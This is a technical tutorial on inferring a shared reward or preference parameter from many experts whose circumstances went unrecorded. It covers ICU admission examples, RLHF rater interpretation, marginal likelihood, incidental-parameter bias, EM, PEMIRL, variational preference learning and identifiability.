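# Learning a shared objective from several experts whose contexts are hidden

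## Several experts, one objective and a hidden context for each

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, and preference learning infers it from what they say they prefer. Both are easiest when the data come from one person, or from a group that behaves like one person. Often, though, the data come from many people who want the same thing but work in different circumstances that nobody recorded. The learner (the statistician or program that fits the model) then has to estimate the shared objective without knowing those circumstances.

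Even if all the intensive-care doctors in a region want as many patients as possible to leave hospital alive and well, they will still make different choices, partly because they have different numbers of free beds. Ramos, Ranzani and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions*, gave 125 Brazilian intensive-care doctors short written cases and randomly varied the number of free beds. One case described a patient whom a panel had judged a poor candidate for intensive care. Doctors told that three beds were free had 2.47 times the odds of admitting this patient, compared with doctors told that one was free. The 95% interval runs from 1.19 to 5.11, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, and it came almost entirely from doctors who answered amid distracting videos, sounds and a timer. Doctors admitted clear-cut candidates almost every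 time, however many beds were free. Real admissions also differ with bed supply. In *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions*, units that usually had free beds admitted younger patients, and more patients who were either mildly or very severely ill, than units short of beds.

Two doctors may agree entirely about a patient but seem to disagree to someone who reads only the charts, because they had different numbers of beds.

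Doctors also know things that the chart leaves out. According to *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025), many decisions about statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, depend on factors that are missing from the medical record or hard to record accurately. Insurance claims leave out even more. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) points out that they contain diagnostic codes but no medical histories or notes on severity, which may be what the doctor based the decision on. Doctors can also differ in how far ahead they plan. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) give the example of weaning patients off a ventilator, and interpret an aggressive approach as a sign that the doctor puts more weight on immediate changes in the patient's state.

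We should not attribute all disagreement between experts to their circumstances. *The ICUPASS Study* (Chacko, Kanna and colleagues, 2026) gave intensive-care staff in the English West Midlands the same ten written cases and asked them to rate how likely they were to admit each patient on a ten-point scale. Even for one patient whom a panel had classed as a clear admission, the middle half of the senior doctors' ratings spanned six points. But respondents were answering for their own unit under its usual conditions, which the form did not record. The doctors may have had different units in mind or different views of what intensive care is for, and the survey cannot separate these explanations.

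### The model

An *expert* is a person or system whose actions or judgements serve as data about the objective. An expert needs no special skill, so a paid rater who compares two chatbot answers counts. The *shared objective*, written $\theta$, is the reward or preference parameter that all the experts are assumed to have in common. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same letter for the reward parameter that a human knows and a robot has to find out. The *context* of expert $i$, written $c_i$, is whatever affects that expert's behaviour, differs between experts and is missing from the data. All three conditions must hold, so if the hospital logs the number of free beds next to each decision, the bed count is ordinary data and no longer context.

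The data are of two kinds, demonstrations and judgements. A *demonstration* is a record of an expert acting. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026), for example, takes its demonstrations from the historical records of children on ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The records did not explicitly state when clinicians intervened, so the researchers counted an action whenever a control setting changed by more than a threshold that physicians had chosen. A *judgement* is an expert's verdict on options that someone else has proposed, usually a choice between two. Here the context may be only how the expert interprets the question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who said of "helpful" and "harmless" that for the most part they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts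 as they see fit".

The whole model is one chain with three levels:

$$\theta \text{ is fixed}, \qquad c_i \sim G, \qquad D_i \sim p(D_i \mid \theta, c_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

The $N$ experts share one objective, $\theta$, and each gets a context at random from the *context distribution* $G$. The objective and the context together determine the probability of everything the expert does or says, and $D_i$ is the part that the learner observes from expert $i$. Given $\theta$ and the contexts, the experts' data are independent of one another.

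The formula treats the contexts as independent draws, which fails if a flu epidemic fills every ward in the region at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raise the same concern about people who rate chatbot answers: strain at work could shift their preferences, and raters under the same conditions could shift together. They propose an audit to test this hypothesis, but nobody has measured the effect yet. The formula also holds $c_i$ constant across everything in $D_i$. Bed counts change overnight, so for some purposes $i$ should index shifts rather than doctors. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) divides contexts even more finely, with a separate context for each pairing of a user and a task, and independent answers within it.

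The strongest assumption is that all the experts share a single $\theta$. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, drop this assumption and write the utility of an option $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where the hidden context $z$ can stand for anything the learned model does not take as input, including differences in what annotators want. The chain above is narrower because it allows experts to differ in their situation but not in their aim. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic doubt that people often have no settled opinion and build an answer on the spot from cues around them, in which case there is no $\theta$ behind the answer to recover.

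### From an objective to actions and judgements

What remains is to spell out $p(D_i \mid \theta, c_i)$. For demonstrations the standard tool is the *Markov decision process*, a model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state (which depends only on the present state and action, hence "Markov"), a reward $r_\theta(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert wants a policy that makes the expected discounted total

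$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

as large as possible.

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future reward counts. In an example with invented numbers, two doctors have the same rewards, which are 2 for removing the ventilator today and 10 in three days for waiting, with nothing else at stake. The doctor with $\gamma = 0.9$ values waiting at $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ and waits, while the doctor with $\gamma = 0.5$ values it at $0.5^3 \times 10 = 1.25$ and removes the ventilator.

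A perfect maximiser takes the best action every time. That is awkward for statistics, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, because people in the same recorded state do choose differently, and a model that allows only one action per state cannot account for it. The usual remedy is the *softmax choice rule*, under which an expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

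$$\pi_{\theta,c}(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q_{\theta,c}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q_{\theta,c}(s,a')}.$$

Here $Q_{\theta,c}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and carrying on by the same rule afterwards. It solves the equation

$$Q_{\theta,c}(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \log \sum_{a'} \exp Q_{\theta,c}(s',a'),$$

in which the logarithm of the summed exponentials acts as a smoothed maximum over the next actions. (The general rule divides each $Q$ by a noise scale. Setting the scale to 1, as here, amounts to choosing the units of reward.) With the ventilator numbers, the doctor with $\gamma = 0.5$ now removes it today with probability 0.68 instead of always, and the doctor with $\gamma = 0.9$ does so about once in 200 times.

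The context can enter these formulas in several places. A different planning horizon changes $\gamma$. A bed shortage changes which actions are available or what follows from them, and a doctor with a private test result responds to a fuller state than the recorded one. Given $\theta$ and $c_i$, the probability of a demonstration is the product of the policy's probabilities for all the recorded actions and the probabilities of the state changes. The learner can infer nothing about the reward from the state changes, but may be able to infer something about the context.

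Economists developed much the same model, called *dynamic discrete choice*, in the 1980s, more than a decade before inverse reinforcement learning. They attribute the randomness in the expert's choices to private shocks to the value of each action, whereas the machine-learning version gives the expert a bonus for keeping the policy random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models yield the same policy and the same distribution of data when their scales match, so they share one likelihood.

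The economists' shocks can also be seen as a hidden context, but they change with every decision. In the three-level model, $c_i$ is the part of the hidden context that stays the same from one decision to the next.

For judgements there is usually no sequence of states, only two options side by side. The softmax rule with two options is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}},$$

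where $u$ is the value of an option to the expert. Say that a rater compares a short answer worth 2 with a long answer worth 1. The short one wins with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1) \approx 0.73$. If both values rise by 10 the probability is still 0.73, since only the difference counts. With a hidden context, $u(a)$ becomes $u_\theta(a,c)$. Another rater, who took "helpful" to mean "thorough", might put the short answer at 1 and the long one at 2, and would then pick the short one with probability 0.27. Both raters can share one $\theta$ if it holds the worth of each answer under either reading, with $c_i$ recording which reading the rater took.

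### What the learner has and what it wants

Whether the learner can tell which records came from the same expert makes a large difference. If 100 raters make ten comparisons each, *grouped data* consist of 100 bundles of ten, and all the comparisons in a bundle share one $c_i$. *Anonymous data* contain the same 1,000 comparisons without the index $i$. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) formalizes this contrast with a model in which every annotator has a stable hidden type. An anonymous channel delivers single answers with no link between them, and a repeat channel delivers two answers to the same question from the same annotator. Such repeats are a special case of grouped data, which can also link one person's answers to different questions.

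A code number is enough to group data by annotator, even if it can't be traced to a name, so "anonymous" here does not refer to privacy. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a median of 67 comparisons per annotator in the Community Alignment dataset, although participants were told that nobody should be able to trace the data to any individual. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses two public preference datasets, MultiPref, which has annotator codes, and HelpSteer2, which does not. For HelpSteer2 it uses each annotation's position in the file instead, and notes that this is not meant to recover who the annotators were.

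A learner may want to estimate $\theta$, $G$ or the individual $c_i$ from such data. Someone training a machine to act needs $\theta$. A health authority needs $G$ to find out how often doctors work under a shortage, and so does anyone predicting the choices of a doctor who is not yet in the data. An individual $c_i$ matters to someone dealing with a particular expert, for example to decide whether an odd refusal came from a full ward or from poor judgement. Each new expert adds evidence about $\theta$ and $G$, but also adds a new $c_i$, on which only that expert's own records bear directly. *Identifiability* is the question of whether unlimited data could determine any of these quantities.

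### Why it matters for AI systems

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe AI alignment as the problem of getting a machine to pursue people's real objective when it does not know that objective at the start. In practice, chatbot developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict the comparisons, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well on the reward model. The evidence about $\theta$ therefore comes from many strangers, each with their own context.

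AI developers publish little about their annotators' contexts. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Developers mostly explained how they had set up the comparisons, but gave few details on how they selected and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might influence the data. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which draws on his survey, reports on major models almost stopped covering annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

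The datasets open to outside researchers are not much better. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, these datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers, the label for the preferred one and often a timestamp. Some also include rater codes. They usually don't record time on task, breaks, workload or the material the rater had seen beforehand.

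## Integrating the hidden context out

The learner cannot use the probability $p(D_i \mid \theta, c_i)$ directly, because nobody recorded $c_i$. What the learner can do is average it over all the contexts that expert $i$ might have had, giving each the weight it has in $G$. The result is the probability of the expert's data given $\theta$ and $G$ alone. Because the contexts are independent draws, the probability of the whole dataset is a product:

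$$L(\theta, G) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \int p(D_i \mid \theta, c)\, dG(c).$$

This is the *marginal likelihood*. Integrating the context out means looking for the $\theta$, and usually also the $G$, that maximizes it. Several values may tie, which is the problem of identifiability. If there are $K$ context types with shares $w_1, \dots, w_K$, the integral is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k\, p(D_i \mid \theta, k)$.

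In an invented example, raters compare a long answer with a short one on each of two questions. On question A the two answers are equally good. On question B the long one is better, and a neutral rater would choose it with log-odds of 2. (The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's. In the Bradley–Terry model they equal the difference in value.) Half the raters take "helpful" to mean thorough, which adds 2 to the log-odds of the long answer on both questions. The other half take it to mean concise, which subtracts 2. Log-odds of $x$ correspond to a probability of $\Lambda(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The thorough-minded raters therefore choose the long answer with probability $\Lambda(2) = 0.881$ on A and $\Lambda(4) = 0.982$ on B, and the concise-minded raters choose it with probability 0.119 on A and 0.5 on B.

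Suppose that every rater answers both questions. In grouped data, the chance that a rater picks the long answer twice is

$$\tfrac12 (0.881 \times 0.982) + \tfrac12 (0.119 \times 0.5) = 0.462.$$

In anonymous data the learner has to average each record separately, and gets $0.5 \times 0.741 = 0.371$ for two long choices. For an expert with records $y_{i1}, y_{i2}, \dots$ the two formulas are

$$\text{grouped: } \int \prod_j p(y_{ij} \mid \theta, c)\, dG(c), \qquad \text{anonymous: } \prod_j \int p(y_{ij} \mid \theta, c)\, dG(c).$$

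The grouped figure is higher because a rater who favours long answers on A also does so on B. This surplus of consistent raters is evidence about the contexts, and a learner who takes one integral per record ignores it. Anonymous demonstrations still preserve some of this evidence, because all the actions within one demonstration share a context. The learner can therefore take one integral per demonstration without knowing which doctor produced it.

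### Ignoring the context

The simplest approach is to ignore the contexts and fit one log-odds to everyone's choices. On question B the pooled choice rate is $(0.982 + 0.5)/2 = 0.741$, so the fitted log-odds are $\log(0.741/0.259) \approx 1.05$, about half the true value. Adding more raters reduces the uncertainty around this estimate but does not correct the error.

This *attenuation* comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens near 0 and 1. A rater with no leaning would choose the long answer with probability 0.881. A leaning that adds 2 to the log-odds raises this by 0.10, but one that subtracts 2 lowers it by 0.38, so the average moves towards one half. Linear models don't have this problem, as Remiro-Azócar (2022) shows for medical trials in *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis*. If a treatment adds the same amount to every patient's outcome,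 it adds that amount to the average too, however much the patients vary. Odds ratios lack this property. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), a treatment adds 1 to everyone's log-odds, but half the patients start from −1.5 and half from 0.5. The pooled log-odds rise by only 0.79, and would rise by less if the two halves started further apart.

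Attenuation does more than change the units of $\theta$, which are arbitrary, because it shrinks small differences proportionally more than large ones. With contexts of +2 and −2, a true log-odds of 1 becomes 0.45 and a true log-odds of 4 becomes 2.74, so no single rescaling can correct the estimates.

The amount of shrinkage also depends on the pool of experts. If the contexts were +1 and −1, the pooled estimate on question B would be 1.67 instead of 1.05, and a learner who compared the two pools might conclude that their experts wanted different things. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026) shows the same effect in 100 simulated datasets of 10,000 people. The treatment effect was constant, but the estimated odds ratios drifted towards the true one as the variance of an omitted variable fell over time.

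The pooled model is enough for someone who only wants to predict what the next rater from the same pool will choose on question B. It gives the correct probability, 0.741.

### Estimating one context per expert

If the data are grouped, the learner could instead treat every $c_i$ as an unknown number and estimate all of them along with $\theta$. This can be just as wrong as ignoring them, but in the opposite direction.

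Neyman and Scott discovered this problem in 1948. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (Zhang, 2026) works out a version in which each of many units has its own unknown mean, and the learner measures every unit $T$ times with the same error variance $\sigma^2$. Maximum likelihood estimates each unit's mean by the average of its measurements. Because the measurements lie closer overall to their own average than to the true mean, the errors look too small, and the estimated variance converges to $(T-1)\sigma^2/T$. With two measurements per unit, this is half the true variance, even with a million units. Statisticians call the unit means *incidental parameters* because every new unit adds another one.

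*Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) gives the rule of thumb that the bias is of the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With 100 raters making ten comparisons each, there are about 100 parameters and 1,000 observations, so the ratio is about 0.1. Recruiting more raters doesn't change this ratio, but asking each rater for more comparisons lowers it.

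For binary choices the damage is easy to calculate. Let rater $i$ choose the long answer with log-odds $c_i$ on question A and $c_i + \theta$ on question B, where $\theta = 2$. Raters who choose the long answer both times, or neither time, drop out of the calculation: the best-fitting $c_i$ is infinite, and then any $\theta$ fits them perfectly. For a rater who chose it exactly once, the best-fitting $c_i$ is $-\theta/2$, which puts the two log-odds at $-\theta/2$ and $\theta/2$. Suppose that $n_B$ raters chose the long answer only on B and $n_A$ only on A. With the fitted contexts filled in, their likelihood is

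$$\Lambda(\theta/2)^{2 n_B}\, \Lambda(-\theta/2)^{2 n_A},$$

which is largest at $\hat\theta = 2 \log (n_B/n_A)$. But whatever a rater's true context, the odds of "only on B" against "only on A" are

$$\frac{(1-\Lambda(c))\,\Lambda(c+\theta)}{\Lambda(c)\,(1-\Lambda(c+\theta))} = e^{-c}\, e^{c+\theta} = e^{\theta}.$$

So $\log(n_B/n_A)$ converges to $\theta$, and the estimate converges to $2\theta$. Out of 10,000 raters in the example, about 2,787 would choose the long answer only on B and 377 only on A, and the learner would estimate $\theta$ as 4 instead of 2. *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models* (Greene, 2004) describes this exaggeration as the standard finding for binary choices in small groups, and it shrinks as the groups grow. In the words of *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018),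 the imprecision of the individual estimates "leaks" into the parameters of interest.

Among raters who chose the long answer exactly once, the probability that they did so on B is $\Lambda(\theta)$, which does not depend on $c_i$. A learner can therefore correct the error by fitting this *conditional likelihood*, which gives the estimate $\log(n_B/n_A)$. This estimate converges to 2. Rasch introduced the method for educational tests in 1960, and Chamberlain brought it into economics in 1980. *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2025) extends it to more complicated hidden effects, without assuming anything about how the contexts are distributed or how they relate to the questions.

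Conditioning discards 68% of the raters in the example and gives no estimate of $G$. It recovers how much better the long answer does on B than on A, but not how good it is on either, because anything that raises both log-odds equally could just as well be context. It also needs more comparisons per rater when contexts change. If each rater has a private leaning that drifts steadily during the session, three comparisons per rater are enough to remove the drift in a linear model, but Dano and colleagues show that the logistic model generally needs more.

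The method's main limitation is that it needs a simple summary of the expert's choices, here the number of long answers, that captures everything those choices reveal about the context. Greene notes that most nonlinear models have no such summary. For example, a planning horizon affects the value of every action through the discount factor, and no count of actions would serve as that summary. *The Projection Solution to the Incidental Parameter Problem* (Chesher, Rosen and Zhang, 2026) offers a more general approach, which checks for each candidate $\theta$ whether any contexts could have produced the data. This requires no assumption about $G$, but it usually gives a range of values for $\theta$ instead of one.

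### What integration assumes

Integration avoids the incidental-parameters problem because it averages over the possible values of $c_i$ instead of estimating one. In the Neyman–Scott example, Zhang shows that integrating over each unit's mean, with equal weight on every possible value, corrects the variance estimate exactly for any number of measurements. That case is unusually easy because its symmetry determines the weights. Normally the learner has to supply or estimate $G$, and the result depends on three premises.

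**The contexts are independent draws from $G$.** Suppose one day's instructions lead every rater to read "helpful" as "concise". They will choose the long answer on B half the time, and a learner who integrates over an even split of readings will conclude that the two answers are equally good. Even 10,000 such raters provide only one draw from $G$. If the learner knows which experts worked under the same instructions, or on the same ward during the same epidemic, it can fix this by taking one integral per batch instead of one per expert.

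**$G$ has the assumed form.** How much this assumption matters depends on the data. With anonymous answers to question B alone, the learner has only the rate of 0.741, so its estimate depends on which contexts it assumes. The estimate is 1.30 if the contexts are assumed to be +1 and −1, 2 if they are +2 and −2, and 2.94 if they are +3 and −3.

A wrong assumption about $G$ does less harm when answers are grouped by rater. Suppose the learner wrongly assumes that the contexts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and estimates its width from raters who answered both A and B. A curve with a standard deviation of about 2.55, together with $\theta = 2$, reproduces the frequencies of all four answer patterns exactly. The learner still gets the right $\theta$ because the odds of "only on B" against "only on A" are $e^\theta$ under any $G$. This result depends on the context simply adding to the log-odds,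 so a learner estimating planning horizons cannot rely on it.

**The context is independent of which questions the expert receives.** Suppose nine in ten of the raters who get question B are thorough-minded, perhaps because they volunteered for that kind of question. Overall, the raters who get B choose the long answer 93.4% of the time. A learner that has the sizes of both contexts right but assumes an even split will estimate the log-odds at about 3.9.

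A platform that assigns questions at random satisfies this premise by design, but doctors and patients do not meet at random, and Dano and colleagues point out that in economic data people often choose their own circumstances. Greene calls the premise "unpalatable". In his simulations with the probit model, which is similar to the logistic model, integrating out the individual effects was worse than estimating each of them, while ignoring them was not necessarily worse.

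In 1978, Mundlak proposed a compromise in which $G$ depends on the observed circumstances $x_i$, so the learner integrates over $G(c \mid x_i)$ instead of $G(c)$. For demonstrations, $x_i$ should include the first recorded state, since a doctor on a crowded ward may start with sicker patients. It need not include the later states, because the model already accounts for how they follow from the doctor's actions. However, the learner then has to get the form of $G(c \mid x_i)$ right.

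### Expectation-maximisation

Integrating out the private shocks in economists' choice models gives the softmax choice rule. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) explains that this integral has a closed form because the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and are drawn afresh for each choice. The integral rarely has a closed form when the hidden context persists from one choice to the next, so the learner needs an algorithm instead.

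When there are a few context types, the usual method is *expectation-maximisation*. The learner starts from a guess at $\theta$ and the shares $w_k$, then repeats two steps.

In the E-step, the learner uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each expert is to be of each type, given the current guess:

$$\rho_{ik} = \frac{w_k\, p(D_i \mid \theta, k)}{\sum_{l} w_l\, p(D_i \mid \theta, l)}.$$

In the M-step, the learner treats these probabilities as fractional memberships and refits everything:

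$$w_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \rho_{ik}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \arg\max_{\theta'} \sum_i \sum_k \rho_{ik} \log p(D_i \mid \theta', k).$$

At the true values in the rater example, someone who chose the long answer on both questions is thorough-minded with probability 0.94, and someone who chose it on neither with probability 0.005. For someone who chose it once, the probability is 0.21, regardless of which question it was. If the learner had only a single anonymous choice of the long answer on B, the probability would be 0.66, not much better than the 0.5 it started with.

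No round can lower the marginal likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a local peak, so in practice one runs it from several starting points. For demonstrations, the M-step takes the most computation because the learner has to solve the planning problem again for every candidate $\theta'$ and every type to find out what an expert of that type would do under $\theta'$.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, make this easy to compute by giving each type its own reward function. The M-step then splits into separate problems, each with a closed-form solution. They applied the method to ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 junctions and dead ends. They found three intentions, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. The method also predicted unseen behaviour better than an earlier one (a log-likelihood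 of −0.65 against −0.73). But their hidden variable can change at every step, and it determines which reward function the animal follows. If all the experts share one $\theta$, the M-step no longer splits, because every expert's data bear on the same reward.

### Variational inference and PEMIRL

When the context is a continuous vector, the learner can't list the types, and the integral is usually too hard to compute. *Variational inference* replaces the exact E-step with a guess. A neural network called an encoder reads an expert's data and outputs a distribution $q(c \mid D_i)$ over contexts. For any such $q$,

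$$\log \int p(D_i \mid \theta, c)\, dG(c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D_i \mid \theta, c)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid D_i)\,\|\,G\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The learner adjusts the encoder and $\theta$ together to push up the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when $q$ is the exact answer that Bayes' rule would give.

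Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, brought an encoder of this kind to inverse reinforcement learning under the name PEMIRL. Their context $m$ comes from an unknown distribution $p(m)$, and the pooled demonstrations $\tau$ follow

$$p(\tau) = \int p(m)\, p(\tau \mid m)\, dm,$$

with one integral per demonstration and no labels to show which demonstrations belong together. Their reward is $r(s,a,m)$, so the context chooses the goal, such as the place that a robot has to reach. What the experts share is the function that turns a context into a reward, which is a looser kind of sharing than a common $\theta$.

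PEMIRL trains three networks: an encoder $q(m \mid \tau)$, a reward $f(s,a,m)$ and a policy $\pi(a \mid s,m)$. The reward network learns to distinguish expert behaviour from the policy's behaviour, and the policy learns to make the two harder to distinguish. This objective doesn't force the networks to use $m$, so, as Yu and colleagues warn, straightforward training could produce a single compromise reward for all contexts.

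Their solution is to reward *mutual information* between context and behaviour, that is, how much one can learn about $m$ by watching $\tau$. Computing this exactly would require the true distribution of $m$ given $\tau$, so they substitute the encoder and add the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(m),\; \tau \sim p(\tau \mid m)}\big[\log q(m \mid \tau)\big].$$

In effect, the program picks a context, generates behaviour for it and checks whether the encoder can recover the context from that behaviour. The encoder can do this only if different contexts lead to different behaviour. Since $p(m)$ is also unknown, the program gets contexts by running real demonstrations through the encoder.

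The experiments used four simulated control tasks. After a single demonstration of a new goal in a maze, PEMIRL's policy scored −7.4, compared with −5.2 for the expert and −18.2 for a version with no context variable. Two imitation methods that also inferred a context, but recovered no usable reward, did about as well as PEMIRL (−6.7 and −7.7), so knowing the reward had not yet brought any advantage.

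PEMIRL's advantage appeared when the researchers moved the barrier in the maze to the other side, so that copying the demonstration no longer worked. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, compared with −29.1 for the reward learned without a context and −28.6 for the best imitator. In a second test, they disabled two legs of a simulated ant. The ant scored 153 with PEMIRL's reward and below zero with every alternative, while an expert scored 331.

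In a separate comparison on the altered maze, removing the mutual-information term lowered the score from −14.1 to −39.2, which was worse than having no context variable at all. However, the term favours contexts that visibly change behaviour, and if the experts' circumstances had no effect on their behaviour, the learner should ignore the context.

### What has replaced it

PEMIRL is now mostly of historical interest, although researchers have built on it. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) adds a second hidden variable for the skill in use at each moment. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same marginal to records from chemical reactors, where the context is the plant's operating mode. More recent work on demonstrations has moved towards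 methods with firmer statistical guarantees. Sheng and colleagues do not use the variational approximation, and van der Laan and colleagues derive valid confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, though their model has no lasting context for each expert.

Variational methods are still common in preference learning. *Variational preference learning* (Poddar et al., 2024) gives each user a hidden vector $z$ and infers it from all of that user's comparisons, so it takes one integral per user and needs data grouped by user. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) uses a particularly simple form, with log-odds equal to a shared part plus a shift for each user, much as in the example of long and short answers. In most of this work, $z$ represents what the user wants rather than circumstances around a common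 aim, but the computation is the same.

The main difficulty is that the model often learns to ignore $z$, a failure known as *posterior collapse*, as Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The reward network can predict most choices from the text alone, and the encoder can bring the KL penalty down to zero by outputting $G$ for everybody. Kim and Kim simulated users who each judged answers by one of four criteria, such as honesty or helpfulness. Variational preference learning collapsed at every setting they tried. With the larger of their two language models, it predicted 57.1% of choices correctly, against 57.4% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with no user variable.

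To fix this, they pair each user with an invented opposite who makes the reverse choice every time, and train the encoder to give the two users mirror-image vectors. Together with a more flexible encoder and reward network, this raised accuracy to 62.2%. However, a vector can vary between users without improving predictions. With only two criteria, the original method mostly avoided collapse at one setting, with 91% of the vector's components active, but still predicted no better than Bradley–Terry.

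Other groups have had problems with the encoder too. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), the encoder began to output invalid numbers in two simulated robot environments, and training broke down. *VISTA* (2026), a method for steering language models with a few survey answers, adopts the mirror-image training but doesn't rely on the encoder alone. It then freezes the reward network and adjusts each user's vector to that user's own answers over 100 optimisation steps. This means estimating one context per expert, but the shared parameters are already fixed, so noise in the individual estimates cannot affect them.

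## What it means for the objective or the contexts to be identifiable

A learner can maximise the marginal likelihood and still fail to identify the objective, because several values of $\theta$ may reach the same maximum. In the example of long and short answers, the rate of 74.1% on question B fits a true log-odds of 1.30, 2 or 2.94, depending on how strong the raters' leanings are. A learner that has only anonymous answers to this one question cannot determine which value is correct, however many answers it collects.

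A hypothesis is a pair $(\theta, G)$. Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if every possible dataset has the same probability under both. A quantity is *identifiable* (or *point identifiable*) if any two observationally equivalent hypotheses give it the same value. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of more than two dozen such terms in economics, Lewbel (2018) asks, roughly, whether we would know $\theta$ if we knew the whole population that the data come from. The answer depends on which hypotheses the learner is willing to consider. A learner who already knows that the leanings are +2 and −2 can work out from the 74.1% that $\theta$ is 2.

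A quantity is *partially identifiable* if the data exclude some values but leave more than one. Suppose the learner knows that half the raters lean one way and half lean the other way by the same amount, but doesn't know the amount. Such leanings pull the choice rate towards one half, so the true log-odds $\theta$ must be at least 1.05, its value if there were no leanings, and could be any larger number. The values that remain form the *identified set*. If the learner also knows that no leaning exceeds 3, the set shrinks to the range from 1.05 to 2.94. If the leanings could have any distribution, every value of $\theta$ fits. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, argues that even a range can be informative, and that it is more credible because it needs weaker assumptions.

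*Generic identifiability* allows for exceptions, as long as a truth drawn at random would have zero probability of being one. Suppose the learner also has a separate sample of raters whose reading of "helpful" it knows. From them it learns that thorough-minded raters choose the long answer at a rate $p_1$ and concise-minded raters at a rate $p_2$. If a share $w$ of the anonymous pool is thorough-minded, the pooled rate is $wp_1 + (1-w)p_2$, and so

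$$w = \frac{\text{pooled rate} - p_2}{p_1 - p_2}.$$

With $p_1 = 0.982$, $p_2 = 0.5$ and a pooled rate of 0.741, the share is one half. The formula fails only if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are equal, in which case any share would fit the pooled rate.

Finally, a reward may be *identifiable up to a constant*, meaning that the learner can find the rewards except for one unknown number added to all of them. This is true of the values in the Bradley–Terry model, because only the differences between them affect choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the usual remedy is a convention, such as making the values sum to zero or setting one option's value to zero. Economists call this a normalisation, and Lewbel warns that it is harmless only if nothing the researcher wants to know depends on it.

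### Too little data, or too little computing power

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) explains that more sampling under the same protocol cannot separate observationally equivalent hypotheses. A different protocol might, such as one that asks each rater a second question. An estimate can be close to the truth by luck, as *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) points out, but the learner could not tell.

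An identifiable quantity may still take more data to estimate than anyone can collect. With the rates of 0.982 and 0.5 above, about 80 anonymous choices are enough to estimate the share $w$ with a standard error of 0.1. If the two kinds of rater chose the long answer at rates of 0.51 and 0.50, the same precision would take about 250,000 choices. Economists call this *weak identification*. Lewbel adds that the usual formulas for standard errors then become unreliable, so the learner may not notice how poor the estimate is. A large enough sample solves this problem, but it would not solve a failure of identifiability.

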